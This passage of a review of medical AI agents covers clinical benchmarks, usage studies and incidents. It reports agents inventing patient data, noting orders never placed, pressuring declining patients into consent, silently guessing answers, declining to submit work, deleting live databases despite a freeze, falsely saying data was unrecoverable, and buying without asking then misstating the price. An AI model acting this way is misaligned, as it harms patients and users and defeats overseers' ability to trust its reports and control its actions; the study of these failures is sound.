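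| | Correct diagnoses in 214 cases | Tokens per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 alone | 51.4% | 14,576 | 32.2 |
| OpenManus | 48.1% | 92,954 | 39.0 |
| OpenManus with a physician-assistant prompt | 56.5% | 142,316 | 54.6 |
| The same, with encouragement to use tools | 60.3% | 168,957 | 68.9 |

The unmodified agent did slightly worse than the model alone and used more than six times as many tokens. It improved after the researchers rewrote its instructions, but they didn't give the new instructions to the plain model. The best version scored nearly nine points higher than Llama-4, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On 200 cases adapted from real hospital records, the best version reached only 28 percent.

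The agent scored 30.3 percent on 862 hard multiple-choice questions, significantly better than the 23.2 percent its underlying model scored alone. However, it used about 100 times as many tokens, and GPT-4.1 scored 28.8 percent without an agent. Looking things up may help more with questions of medical knowledge than with an interview, where the missing facts must come from the patient.

The original OpenManus also made up patients' replies or test results in 97 percent of the 214 cases. In 70 percent of cases, at least one invention got past the filter and influenced the diagnosis, a share that fell to 36 percent with the best version. The improved agent's filter blocked 814 of its 986 inventions, or 83 percent. Liu and colleagues say their measures resolved 89.9 percent, but that figure compares the inventions that got through in the improved agent with those the original agent made.

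Llama-4 dates from 2025, and newer models have had much more training in tool use, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The design of the comparison is still useful. A clinic considering an agent should also run the plain model with the same prompt on the same cases, because otherwise it can't tell what difference the extra steps make.

### Designing the potassium round

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to review potassium for 40 patients each morning. The evidence supports starting a separate conversation for each patient, which ordinary code can do without an orchestrator. It also supports putting the complete request in each conversation, including the doctor's wish to leave out patients on dialysis. This second choice has the strongest support, because Laban and colleagues gave the same model the same information and varied only the timing. If the doctor changes the request halfway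 through, the harness should state the new version in full.

Each conversation should start from values the harness has just read from the laboratory system, rather than from another agent's summary. This follows from the experiments on carried-over errors, though nobody has tested it on a hospital ward. The case for a clinical harness with recovery and checking is good overall, but the hospital would have to switch features off one at a time to find out which ones help. A library of notes from past failures, or a team of agents that discuss each patient, would need its own trial before the hospital relied on it.

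## Tests in simulated hospitals and health records

A hospital can test an agent on copies of patient records before letting it use real ones. Since 2024, researchers have built simulated clinics and record systems for this purpose, some with a language model playing the patient. In a simulation, unlike on a ward, an agent can treat the same patient three times from the same starting point. Researchers can then measure how often it succeeds on all three attempts, as well as its average success rate.

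### From exam questions to patient records

Early tests of medical language models used exam questions, which supply all the facts in a paragraph. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Medmarks* that leading models have largely mastered the older sets. In a real consultation, the doctor has to find the facts first, so Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) turned exam questions into conversations in *AgentClinic*. The model under test plays the doctor. A second model plays the patient and knows only the history and symptoms, a third supplies test results on request, and a fourth compares the doctor's diagnosis with the right answer. The doctor gets 20 exchanges before it has to decide.

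In this format, accuracy could drop to less than a tenth of what a model scored on the written questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the 11 models, diagnosed 62 percent of the patients correctly, and GPT-4 52 percent. Three physicians averaged 54 percent, but with a margin of 28.5 points either way, so comparing the models with them is nearly worthless. Cutting the exchanges from 20 to 10 lowered accuracy from 52 to 25 percent. With GPT-4 as the doctor, accuracy was 52 percent when GPT-4 also played the patient and 46 percent when Mixtral, a weaker model, did, so part of a doctor's score depends on how well the model playing the patient communicates.

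These models are old, and AgentClinic tests nothing after the diagnosis. MedAgentBench, from 2025, tested agents in a simulated health record that follows the FHIR standard. Clinicians wrote its 300 tasks from ten templates, and most need a single step, such as looking up one laboratory value or placing one order. Agents now do well at this kind of work, as GPT-4.1's results on the second version showed. FHIR-AgentBench has 2,931 questions about patient data, and its agents never change anything in a chart. It scores the retrieval of records separately from the answer, so it can detect when an agent gives the right answer after fetching the wrong records.

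### A hundred real consultations

In May 2026, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues published *PhysicianBench*, a much harder test than MedAgentBench. They object that MedAgentBench tests clinical skills one at a time and can grade what an agent intended to do without checking that the record changed. They made 100 tasks in 21 specialties from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a family doctor sends a specialist a written question and the specialist reads the chart and replies with advice. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks.

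For each task, the agent gets 14 tools and a patient's record with the identity replaced and some values altered. Thirteen tools search the record or add to it, and one writes files. In a typical task, the agent must read and interpret the history, place the orders that follow from it and write a note. Tasks take 27 tool calls on average.

The tasks have 670 milestones in total. Code checks the agent's orders by searching the record afterwards for the right drug, dose and frequency. When the agent must calculate a value, such as a stroke risk score, a model extracts the number from the agent's note and code compares it with the value computed from the chart. A model grades the reasoning and the note against a list of required points.

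The best of the 12 models completed about 46 percent of tasks. An agent completes a task only if it passes every milestone, and tasks have nearly seven milestones on average. An agent that passed each milestone 89 percent of the time, independently of the others, would complete about the same share of tasks. The table shows seven of the 12 models.

| Model | Completed in a single run (pass@1) | Completed in all three runs (pass^3) | Average tool calls |
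|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28.0% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18.0% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18.0% | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13.0% | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6.0% | 35.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 5.0% | 42.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.3% | 1.0% | 16.7 |

Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.6 to find out why GPT-5.5 led by so much. The two reached outright wrong conclusions at similar rates, but GPT-5.5 searched the chart more and stuck more closely to what it found. Opus 4.6, for example, wrote that one patient wasn't taking an acid-suppressing drug, although the chart listed one, pantoprazole. But searching more isn't enough by itself. Kimi K2.6 made as many tool calls as GPT-5.5 and completed little more than a third as many tasks.

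On average, clinical reasoning accounted for 50.4 percent of the failed milestones, carrying out actions for 18.8 percent, documentation for 18.4 percent and retrieving data for 12.4 percent. The researchers conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck. The shares alone can't establish this, because if half of all milestones tested reasoning, it would account for about half the failures even if agents failed at every kind of task equally often. In the two models the researchers examined closely, agents marked as failing at reasoning had also usually understood the case but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning that the grader required.

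The failed actions are more worrying because, for both models, most were orders that the agent described correctly in its note but never placed. A doctor who reads "urgent cardiology referral" in the plan would reasonably assume that cardiology has the request. The clinic agent that tells a caller she is all set fails in the same way, but here the misleading statement is in the patient's chart.

One published run contains several of these errors. A 69-year-old woman had secondary adrenal insufficiency, in which the adrenal glands make too little cortisol because the signals that control them are faulty. Opus 4.6 retrieved the relevant records but misread a raised level of the hormone renin as a sign that the glands themselves were diseased. It recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that she didn't need and that can raise blood pressure and lower potassium. It also mentioned an urgent cardiology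 referral but didn't order it, and its final note repeated the wrong diagnosis.

### Failures that come back

GPT-5.5's results over three runs give some idea of how many of its failures are systematic. If all the tasks were equally hard and the runs independent, it would have completed 9.9 percent of them (0.463³) in every run and 84.5 percent in at least one. It actually completed 28.0 percent in every run, and its published pass@3, the share completed at least once, is 57.4 percent. Both gaps are what one would expect if some tasks are much harder than others.

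The published pass@3 needs a correction first. With three runs of 100 tasks, the share completed at least once has to be a whole number, and 57.4 isn't. The paper's formula for pass^3 is (*c*/3)³, where *c* is the number of successes, and this would give fractions, yet every pass^3 in its results is whole. The numbers fit if pass^3 simply counts the tasks with three successes and pass@3 is the average of 1 − (1 − *c*/3)³. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 139 of 300 runs, and only one division of the tasks then matches its scores:

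| Successes in three runs | GPT-5.5's tasks | Expected if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 28 | 10 |
| Two | 21 | 35 |
| One | 13 | 40 |
| None | 38 | 15 |

GPT-5.5 completed 62 of the tasks at least once. After a failed run, another run of the same task also failed 79 percent of the time. If the tasks had all been equally hard, that figure would have been 54 percent. Retrying once would therefore correct about a fifth of the failures, and only if somebody could recognise which attempt was right.

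About 71 percent of GPT-5.5's failed runs were on the 38 tasks it never completed, and the other 29 percent were on tasks it completed in another run. The share of failures on tasks the model had no chance of completing is lower than 71 percent, because an agent with a one in four chance of completing a task will still fail three times in a row 42 percent of the time.

A task that agents always fail may also have a faulty answer key, as several τ-bench tasks did. Physicians reviewed the PhysicianBench tasks over at least two rounds on average, which lowers this risk, but the paper gives no physician scores on the same tasks. The set-up also affects scores. When Tang and Wang ran GPT-5.5 on these tasks for MedHarnessBench, its pass@3 with the original harness was only 38 percent.

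### Insurance approvals and patient outreach

American insurers often require approval before they will pay for a treatment, and much of the work involved is long, rule-bound paperwork. Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) simulated this work in *χ-Bench* (also spelled CHI-Bench). In 25 of its 75 tasks, the agent prepares an approval request for a clinic. In another 25, it reviews a request for an insurer, and in the rest it contacts a patient, carries out an assessment and writes a care plan. The agent works in 20 simulated applications with 87 tools and a handbook of 1,290 documents, and it can't undo a step after submitting it.

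The researchers ran 30 combinations of model and harness three times on every task. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, completed 28.0 percent of tasks in a single run. Its results for the three kinds of work look very different:

| Work | Single run | At least one of three runs | All three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing approval requests | 18.7% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Reviewing approval requests | 41.3% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
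| Contacting patients and planning care | 24.0% | 48.0% | 4.0% |

As a reviewer, Opus 4.6 completed ten of the 25 tasks every time, one more some of the time and the other 14 never, so its failures were almost entirely systematic. With patients, it completed 12 tasks at least once but only one of them every time. This is close to the result expected if all the tasks were equally hard and the runs were independent (56 percent completed at least once and 1.4 percent every time), probably because a conversation with a simulated patient can go differently in each run. An insurer could find out which kinds of request the agent handles and leave the others to its staff. It may not be possible to separate the patient conversations in this way, although 25 tasks are too few to be sure.

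The size of Opus 4.6's lead depends on the grader. With a Claude model grading the parts that code couldn't check, GPT-5.5 scored 20.9 percent. When the researchers replaced the Claude grader with GLM-5.2, a model from another company, Opus 4.6's score fell to 21.8 percent and GPT-5.5's didn't change. A health-care worker had agreed with the Claude grader on 66 of 69 decisions, so GLM-5.2 isn't clearly the better grader.

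Across all 30 combinations, 5,886 runs failed. The researchers sorted them by cause:

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong clinical or procedural judgement | 35.4% |
| A required final action never taken | 23.3% |
| Ran out of time, went in circles, closed the case early or refused | 15.6% |
| Misread or broke a policy | 13.2% |
| Tool error | 10.7% |
| Fault in the harness | 1.0% |
| Invented information | 0.8% |

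Tool errors were concentrated in one harness, DeepAgents, where a single malformed call could end the run. Elsewhere, agents mostly used the tools correctly and rarely made things up. The larger problem was that agents didn't complete the required final action, as with the unplaced orders in PhysicianBench. Only about 13 percent of all runs succeeded, so this breakdown of failures mainly describes systems much weaker than the best one, and the best system's failures may be distributed differently.

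In 337 of the failed runs, a patient declined to join a care programme and the agent kept rewording the offer until the patient said yes. Chen and colleagues rightly count this as a failure, since a yes obtained this way isn't meaningful consent. A program that checked the record only for a "yes" would have passed these runs.

When they also gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 all 25 tasks of one kind in a single session, success fell to between 0 and 8 percent. Klang and colleagues had found a similar drop, but in much older or smaller models. Opus 4.7 never filled its million-token context window, so lack of room can't explain the drop. In the runs the researchers inspected, agents typically had 21 cases open at once, saved partial work on many and finished few. This is another reason to start a separate conversation for each patient.

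In another experiment, GPT-5.5 played both the clinic and the insurer, and success on 23 tasks fell from 30.4 percent to zero. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because both sides had to pass every check. Multiplying GPT-5.5's separate success rates for the two jobs gives an expected rate of about 10 percent. But most cases failed before reaching a decision, including 18 in which the insurer's side never finished the medical director's review.

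Giving an agent more guidance had mixed effects. GPT-5.5's success rate at reviewing requests dropped from 32.0 to 17.3 percent without the part of the handbook that explains each job. When preparing requests, it did slightly better with neither this job guide nor the medical library than with only one of them. With only one, it tended to keep checking and then decline to submit.

### Newer models on other medical work

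GPT-5.5 and the Claude models in these two tests date from the first half of 2026, and later models would probably score higher. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft test from October, includes several models from the autumn. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3 percent of the 75 tasks, compared with 32.0 percent for its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each completed 50.7 percent.

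The work is different, however. The agents analyse images and data, and they don't place orders or deal with patients. Progress is also very uneven:

| Work | Tasks | Most completed by any agent |
|---|---|---|
| Building models to predict medical events or survival | 11 | 11 |
| Answering compound questions from health records | 6 | 6 |
| Finding tumour areas on microscope slides | 10 | 9 |
| Finding planted errors in a large database | 8 | 4 |
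| Identifying abnormalities on CT scans | 10 | 3 |
| Answering questions about MRI scans | 10 | 2 |

The overall percentage means little by itself, because the researchers discarded any category in which every agent passed every task. Each agent also had only one attempt per task, so these results can't be compared with the three-run figures from PhysicianBench.

The researchers asked the same 51 questions about patient records in two ways, split across five tasks or combined into one. Opus 5.5 answered every question correctly both ways, using subagents for the combined task. Opus 5 got 48 right when the questions were split and 27 when they were combined. In the combined task, it skipped 24 of the calculations and filled in whichever answer was most common in the training examples, and nothing in the finished answers showed that these were guesses.

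### An agent that diagnosed better than physicians

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, seems to conflict with these findings. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) built an agent called MIRA on GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than those that struggled with PhysicianBench, and tested it on 574 emergency cases from a Boston hospital. MIRA questions a simulated patient, orders and interprets tests, prescribes drugs, requests operations and admits the patient. On 311 cases that physicians also worked through, it reached the right diagnosis 87.8 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent for four board-certified physicians and 71.1 percent for a separate group of six, mostly still in training.

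MIRA's 11 tools offer more than 85,000 options. More than 80,000 of these are codes for medical procedures, which the agent finds with a text search. It chooses blood tests from a list of 246, and constrained decoding stops it from ordering a test that isn't on the list.

Every patient in the main test had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. Accuracy ranged from 98.6 percent for appendicitis, which made up about a quarter of the cases, to 72.4 percent for pneumonia. A hospital with more pneumonia and less appendicitis should therefore expect lower average accuracy. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), a referee of the first version objected that the cases left out patients with several illnesses or with vague complaints, who are common in emergency departments. The referee also noted that if the agent ordered a test the hospital hadn't performed,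 the system returned "N/A". A real laboratory would have produced a result, which might have been misleading.

The simulated patient also makes the work easier, because it answers from a history that a doctor had already taken and written up, with much of the information already sorted. The physicians questioned the same patient as MIRA, but had to use a chat window and an unfamiliar ordering screen. As another referee put it, the task suited a language model better than a human.

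Grading explains most of the remaining difference. MIRA's headline score counts correct diagnoses, whereas a PhysicianBench task fails if a single required order is missing. Many of MIRA's successes would have failed under that rule. Among cases that both MIRA and the board-certified physicians had diagnosed correctly, MIRA requested 53.5 percent of the procedures that the hospital had carried out, and the physicians requested 38.3 percent. Some of the missing procedures may have been unnecessary, since the comparison is with what one hospital did. In PhysicianBench, Opus 4.6 completed 43.6 percent of the diagnosis tasks and 21.0 percent of the treatment-planning tasks.

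The published version addresses several of the referees' objections by adding the board-certified physicians, checks on prescribing safety and a test in which some patients should be sent home. In that test, a modified MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed it, along with six of the 20 patients with clots in the lung who could have been discharged. For an emergency department, admitting patients unnecessarily is better than sending home those who need care, though it takes up beds.

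A physician who reviewed 56 of MIRA's cases found no dangerous drug interactions, allergy conflicts or doses unsuited to the patient's kidneys. With so few cases, the true rate of any one of these problems could still be as high as about 5 percent. In the same patients, 15 of 468 prescriptions gave the wrong route, for example by mouth instead of into a vein. That is about one wrong route for every four patients.

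Ferber and colleagues also tested MIRA with six changes to the simulated patient's traits. When they changed the patient's sex, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.5 to 17.5. The fall wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for testing six changes, but 80 cases per change are too few to rule out a serious effect. The data are therefore too weak to support their claim that accuracy held steady.

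A newer model would probably do better, and might need less help from the software around it. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes a case like this with AMIE, a Google system from a paper published alongside MIRA. AMIE's elaborate design gave an old Gemini model a large advantage, which almost vanished with a newer Gemini model. MIRA would still need its connections to the health record, because even the best model needs some way to place an order.

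### Advice without a clinician

*The anatomy of a personal health agent*, also published in *Nature* in 2026, describes a Google system for people at home. The system combines measurements from wearable devices with health records. One specialised agent analyses the numbers, another supplies medical knowledge and a third acts as a coach. Using a separate agent for the numbers makes sense because, according to the paper, language models are still unreliable at reasoning about long series of measurements.

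Google's health AI agent did better than the company's ordinary Gemini model on personal health tasks, but 17 percent of its summaries had safety gaps (Diaz, 2026, *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*). A gap could be anything from a missing line of standard advice to a missed warning sign, so the percentage is a poor measure of danger. Still, people reading about their own heart rate at home usually have nothing to check a flawed summary against, whereas a hospital doctor can compare it with the chart and the patient.

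### What happens outside the simulation

In PhysicianBench, every run starts from a fresh copy of the record, and only the agent changes it. An agent that never rereads the chart before ordering would do no worse in this simulation, but on a ward, where other people also change the record, it could cause a double dose. The simulated patient's condition doesn't change. If the agent orders the wrong drug, the grader marks the order wrong, but the patient shows no effects, such as a rise in blood pressure, that could alert the agent to its mistake.

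Simulated people are another weakness of these tests. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patient's answers are probably tidier than real speech in an emergency department. When Schmidgall and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to act out a gender bias in consultations, it openly refused in 25 of 215 conversations. A model trained to be considerate may be a poor stand-in for a patient who distrusts the doctor, let alone one who is drunk or in severe pain. Catherine Pope, a sociologist of medicine at Oxford, told the *Financial Times* that such studies are at "some remove from the messy, complex, human world of everyday healthcare".

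The scores don't predict how often an agent would succeed on an ordinary day, because the researchers chose the cases. PhysicianBench includes only consultations that needed at least two steps of reasoning and several sources of data, so 46 percent is probably too low for a typical request. MIRA's 88 percent is probably too high for a typical emergency patient. To estimate its own rate, a hospital would have to count how often each kind of request arrives and test the agent on a matching sample.

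Above all, none of these tests includes the doctor who receives the agent's work. A doctor who compares every note with the orders would catch the referral that the agent named but never placed and could fix it in a minute, but one who has 30 more notes to sign may not check if the last 50 were fine. How many of an agent's errors reach a patient depends on how often doctors check, which rerunning the agent on a simulated chart can't measure.

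## Evidence from agents in actual use

Researchers have to study agents already in use to find out how often people check an agent's work and what happens when they don't. These studies rely on three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of the people who build agents | How teams restrict, test and supervise their agents | Projects that failed before release, and errors the team doesn't know about |
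| Usage records | How long agents run and how often people step in | Whether the finished work was right |
| Incident reports | How one particular failure came about | How common such failures are |

### What builders put into use

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. The survey figures here come from the 86 responses about agents that were in production or on trial with real users.

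In 68 percent of cases, these agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47 percent they take fewer than five. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of completing ten steps without an error, but only a 25 percent chance of completing 27. Limiting the number of steps therefore lets a person check the work before many errors build up.

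Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of the main steps in advance. One of these teams runs an agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians. The agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, and the model can choose how to proceed only within each stage. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints. That agent worked in a sealed-off environment, with automatic checks before any change reached the real system. Another team's agent investigates software faults but can only read the live system, so it writes a report and engineers make the repair.

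Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own harness instead of using one of the orchestration frameworks described earlier, partly because the basic loop is simple to write. In the wider survey, however, 61 percent used a framework. At least one team kept an old model running alongside newer ones, because an upgrade can break an agent whose prompts and tests suit the old model.

Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation. Of these, 74 percent (23 people) relied on people to judge the agent's work, 52 percent used a model judge and 42 percent used fixed rules. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers. In insurance work, a team may learn of an error only when an approval is late or somebody loses money. The insurance team has a model judge rate its confidence in each answer. Experts then check the low-rated answers and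 a random sample of the high-rated ones. The random sample is the only part of this process that can reveal mistakes in answers the judge rated highly.

The survey can't show that these restrictions make agents reliable. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and studied systems that had reached users, so they had no comparable group of failed projects. Builders do believe in the restrictions, though. When asked for their top development priority, 38 percent chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, and 3 percent chose governance.

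A smaller study found similar caution. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. Seven companies used AI only as an assistant, four gave agents bounded tasks such as reviewing code, and one had several agents working together. None let agents build or maintain whole systems.

Four of the 12 companies had built more ambitious agents than they were willing to use in regular work. One of them, which is subject to safety regulation, had agents that broke down malfunction scenarios and rated their severity. The rules required documented limits on a tool's behaviour, which the company couldn't provide because the agents' output varied from run to run. All four companies with task agents had a person verify the output, and one required two people for code review. Alvanakis Apostolou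 and colleagues point out that this checking becomes harder to sustain as agents produce more.

### How much freedom users give agents

Usage records suggest that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

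Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many mistakes users missed. An interruption also comes after the agent has started to act. By then, a programmer can usually still restore the old version of a file, but a prescription may already have reached the pharmacy.

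The typical turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and compares these times with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The company concedes that the two figures measure different things, since one is the agent's running time and the other is the time a person would need. The argument is also weakened by the fact that METR's figure is for a 50 percent chance of success, because someone who needs the work to be right has good reason to delegate shorter tasks.

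A second sample covered 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls, and 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified each call without seeing the rest of the run. People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, probably in part because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, so these averages may not apply in other settings, such as clinics.

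Agents also increasingly have tools that can change things. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of 177,436 agent tools over 16 months. The share of downloads for tools that can act, rather than only read, rose from 27 to 65 percent. This is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8 percent, because editing a file changes something but is easy to reverse. Downloads also don't measure how often anyone uses a tool.

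OpenAI's records show that people are delegating larger jobs to agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. Its weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Each week, more than a tenth of users ran at least three agents at once at some point. Among people with individual accounts, the share who submitted a task estimated to take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. In May 2026, according to OpenAI, more than 70 percent of users delegated a task that would take a person over an hour.

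These figures measure what people asked for, not whether they got it. The median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but that doesn't show that agents completed more work, because an agent also generates tokens when it repeats steps without making progress. OpenAI employees and paid contractors wrote the study.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring results. It draws on almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7 percent of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5 percent. Only 59.4 percent of agent-written code ended up in the versions users saved to their projects. Yet a model judge rated the success of 87.5 percent of sessions at 50 or more out of 100.

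Users can complain often and still have mostly successful sessions if they correct the agent's work as they go. In the recovery formula used earlier, much of *r*, the share of errors that somebody catches, would then come from the programmer. A patient on the phone with a clinic's booking agent can't catch its errors this way because she doesn't see the calendar.

In sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code, users kept 65.0 percent of it, compared with 55.9 percent when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues caution that users may have kept more because they checked less carefully. The code from these sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. Sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code rose from under 20 percent of the total in February to over 50 percent in recent months.

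The logs may also be missing sessions that users gave up on. The average success rating was 73.2, but it would fall to 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions were missing for this reason and were each rated zero.

Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks, whereas Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely asked. About 69 percent of the SWE-chat data comes from Claude Code, so the choice of product can't explain much of the difference. The two groups may have counted different things. Anthropic's reasons for stopping include offering the user a choice of approaches and gathering test results, which a stricter definition of asking for clarification might leave out.

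### Three failures, step by step

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had put the project under a freeze, so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. The agent nevertheless ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back. This was wrong, and he recovered the data himself.

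The agent's explanation was that it had panicked after some queries returned nothing, but this is weak evidence of the cause, since such an explanation can be plausible but untrue. The important failure was that an agent doing development work could reach the live database, and the freeze didn't block its commands. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which would have prevented the deletion whatever led the agent to attempt it. The false statement about the rollback was a second failure, and it could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it.

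Nine months later, something similar happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), an agent from the company Cursor was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that its credentials didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, and this deleted the live database.

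TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The agent had found an access token that also worked outside the staging environment. Railway's software deleted the volume after a single call, with no confirmation step, and the backups were on the same volume. A token restricted to staging would have stopped the deletion, and backups stored elsewhere would have made it much less serious. Hospitals that let an agent practise on a training copy of the health record should make sure that its credentials don't also open the real one.

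The third case involves OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. A journalist asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and logged it into his grocery accounts, which had his credit card on file. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to another service and bought a dozen for $13.19. Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. Operator later reported the price as $19.68, according to The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025).

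Operator was supposed to ask before any purchase, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had failed to do so. The company already knew this safeguard was imperfect. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, in tests on 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in an average of 92 percent of the cases that needed it. At that rate, if each case is independent, the agent has only a 19 percent chance of asking every time in a series of 20 such actions. In an earlier test without the safeguards, 100 typical requests led to 13 errors. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

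An account with no saved card would have prevented the purchase, and so would software that required the user's confirmation instead of leaving the model to decide when to ask. This check is harder to build for an agent that works through a browser, because the harness receives only a click on a web page. If the agent has to call a tool named `place_order`, the harness can hold that call until the user approves it.

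### Why incident lists give no failure rate

Incident lists can't establish a failure rate because they don't give the total number of failures or runs. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. If those were all the failures, the rate would be about one in 5,300 over a million runs, or one in 5.3 million over a billion. A longer list also doesn't mean that agents are getting worse, since use may be growing faster than the list. The number of Codex users alone grew fivefold in five months.

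The count of failures is also incomplete, and skewed towards the kinds that people notice and publicise. The AI Incident Database's entry for the egg purchase, *Incident 1028*, is based on a single report by a newspaper columnist who received an alert from his bank card. If Operator had made the same mistake for someone who didn't write for a newspaper, the database would probably have no entry. A booking agent's error, such as putting a patient on the wrong doctor's list, is even less likely to be recorded, because the clinic may assume that a receptionist made it.

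Entries can also be wrong. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to write incident summaries. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (OECD, 2025) describes permanent data loss, but Lemkin got his data back. Lists like these are useful for finding failures to test for, such as a credential that works where it shouldn't.

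### What hospitals and clinics actually run

The best-documented deployment in health care mostly finds and summarises information. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a university hospital linked to the Catholic University of Louvain in Belgium. It runs inside the hospital's record system and answers questions using patient data, hospital documents and medical literature. The model, Qwen3-235B, runs on the hospital's own computers, so patient data doesn't leave the hospital.

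In a one-month pilot, 28 doctors held 482 conversations with the assistant, and 64 percent of them used it daily. Summarising, finding information and drafting notes made up more than 70 percent of the interactions. The hospital then opened it to all staff, and 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations over five months, or about three per user each month, compared with 17 in the pilot. A drop was to be expected, since pilots tend to attract enthusiasts and some staff may have joined late. More than half of the clinicians used the assistant at least weekly.

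These figures measure use, and people can use a tool regularly without noticing all its mistakes. Users also sent less feedback after the pilot. Yuksel takes this as a sign that routine use reduces voluntary reporting, and recommends automatic monitoring in addition to user feedback. A hospital that relied on complaints could easily assume that the tool was accurate because few people complained.

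Agents that change records are in use too, mainly for administrative work. The booking agents from Amazon, Zocdoc and Sierra described at the start write to real calendars, and the insurance agent in the survey by Pan and colleagues prepares approvals. *What Should Health Care Do About AI's Lack of Guardrails?* (2026), from the health-policy organisation KFF, describes AI systems as already used in hospital billing and scheduling, and increasingly in decisions about patients.

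Utah went further in January 2026, when it announced a pilot in which a system from the company Doctronic could renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors would first review 250 renewals in each class of medicine. If all 250 were correct, the rule for runs without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate was below about 1.2 percent, which would still allow up to about 120 errors in 10,000 later renewals. Renewals are easier than new prescriptions because a doctor has already chosen the drug, but a renewal can still be wrong if the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since.

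### How little clinical testing there has been

Reviewing an agent's decisions can show whether doctors agree with them. To find out whether patients do better or worse, researchers need a prospective trial. They decide in advance what to measure and then follow patients, preferably after randomly assigning them to care with or without the agent.

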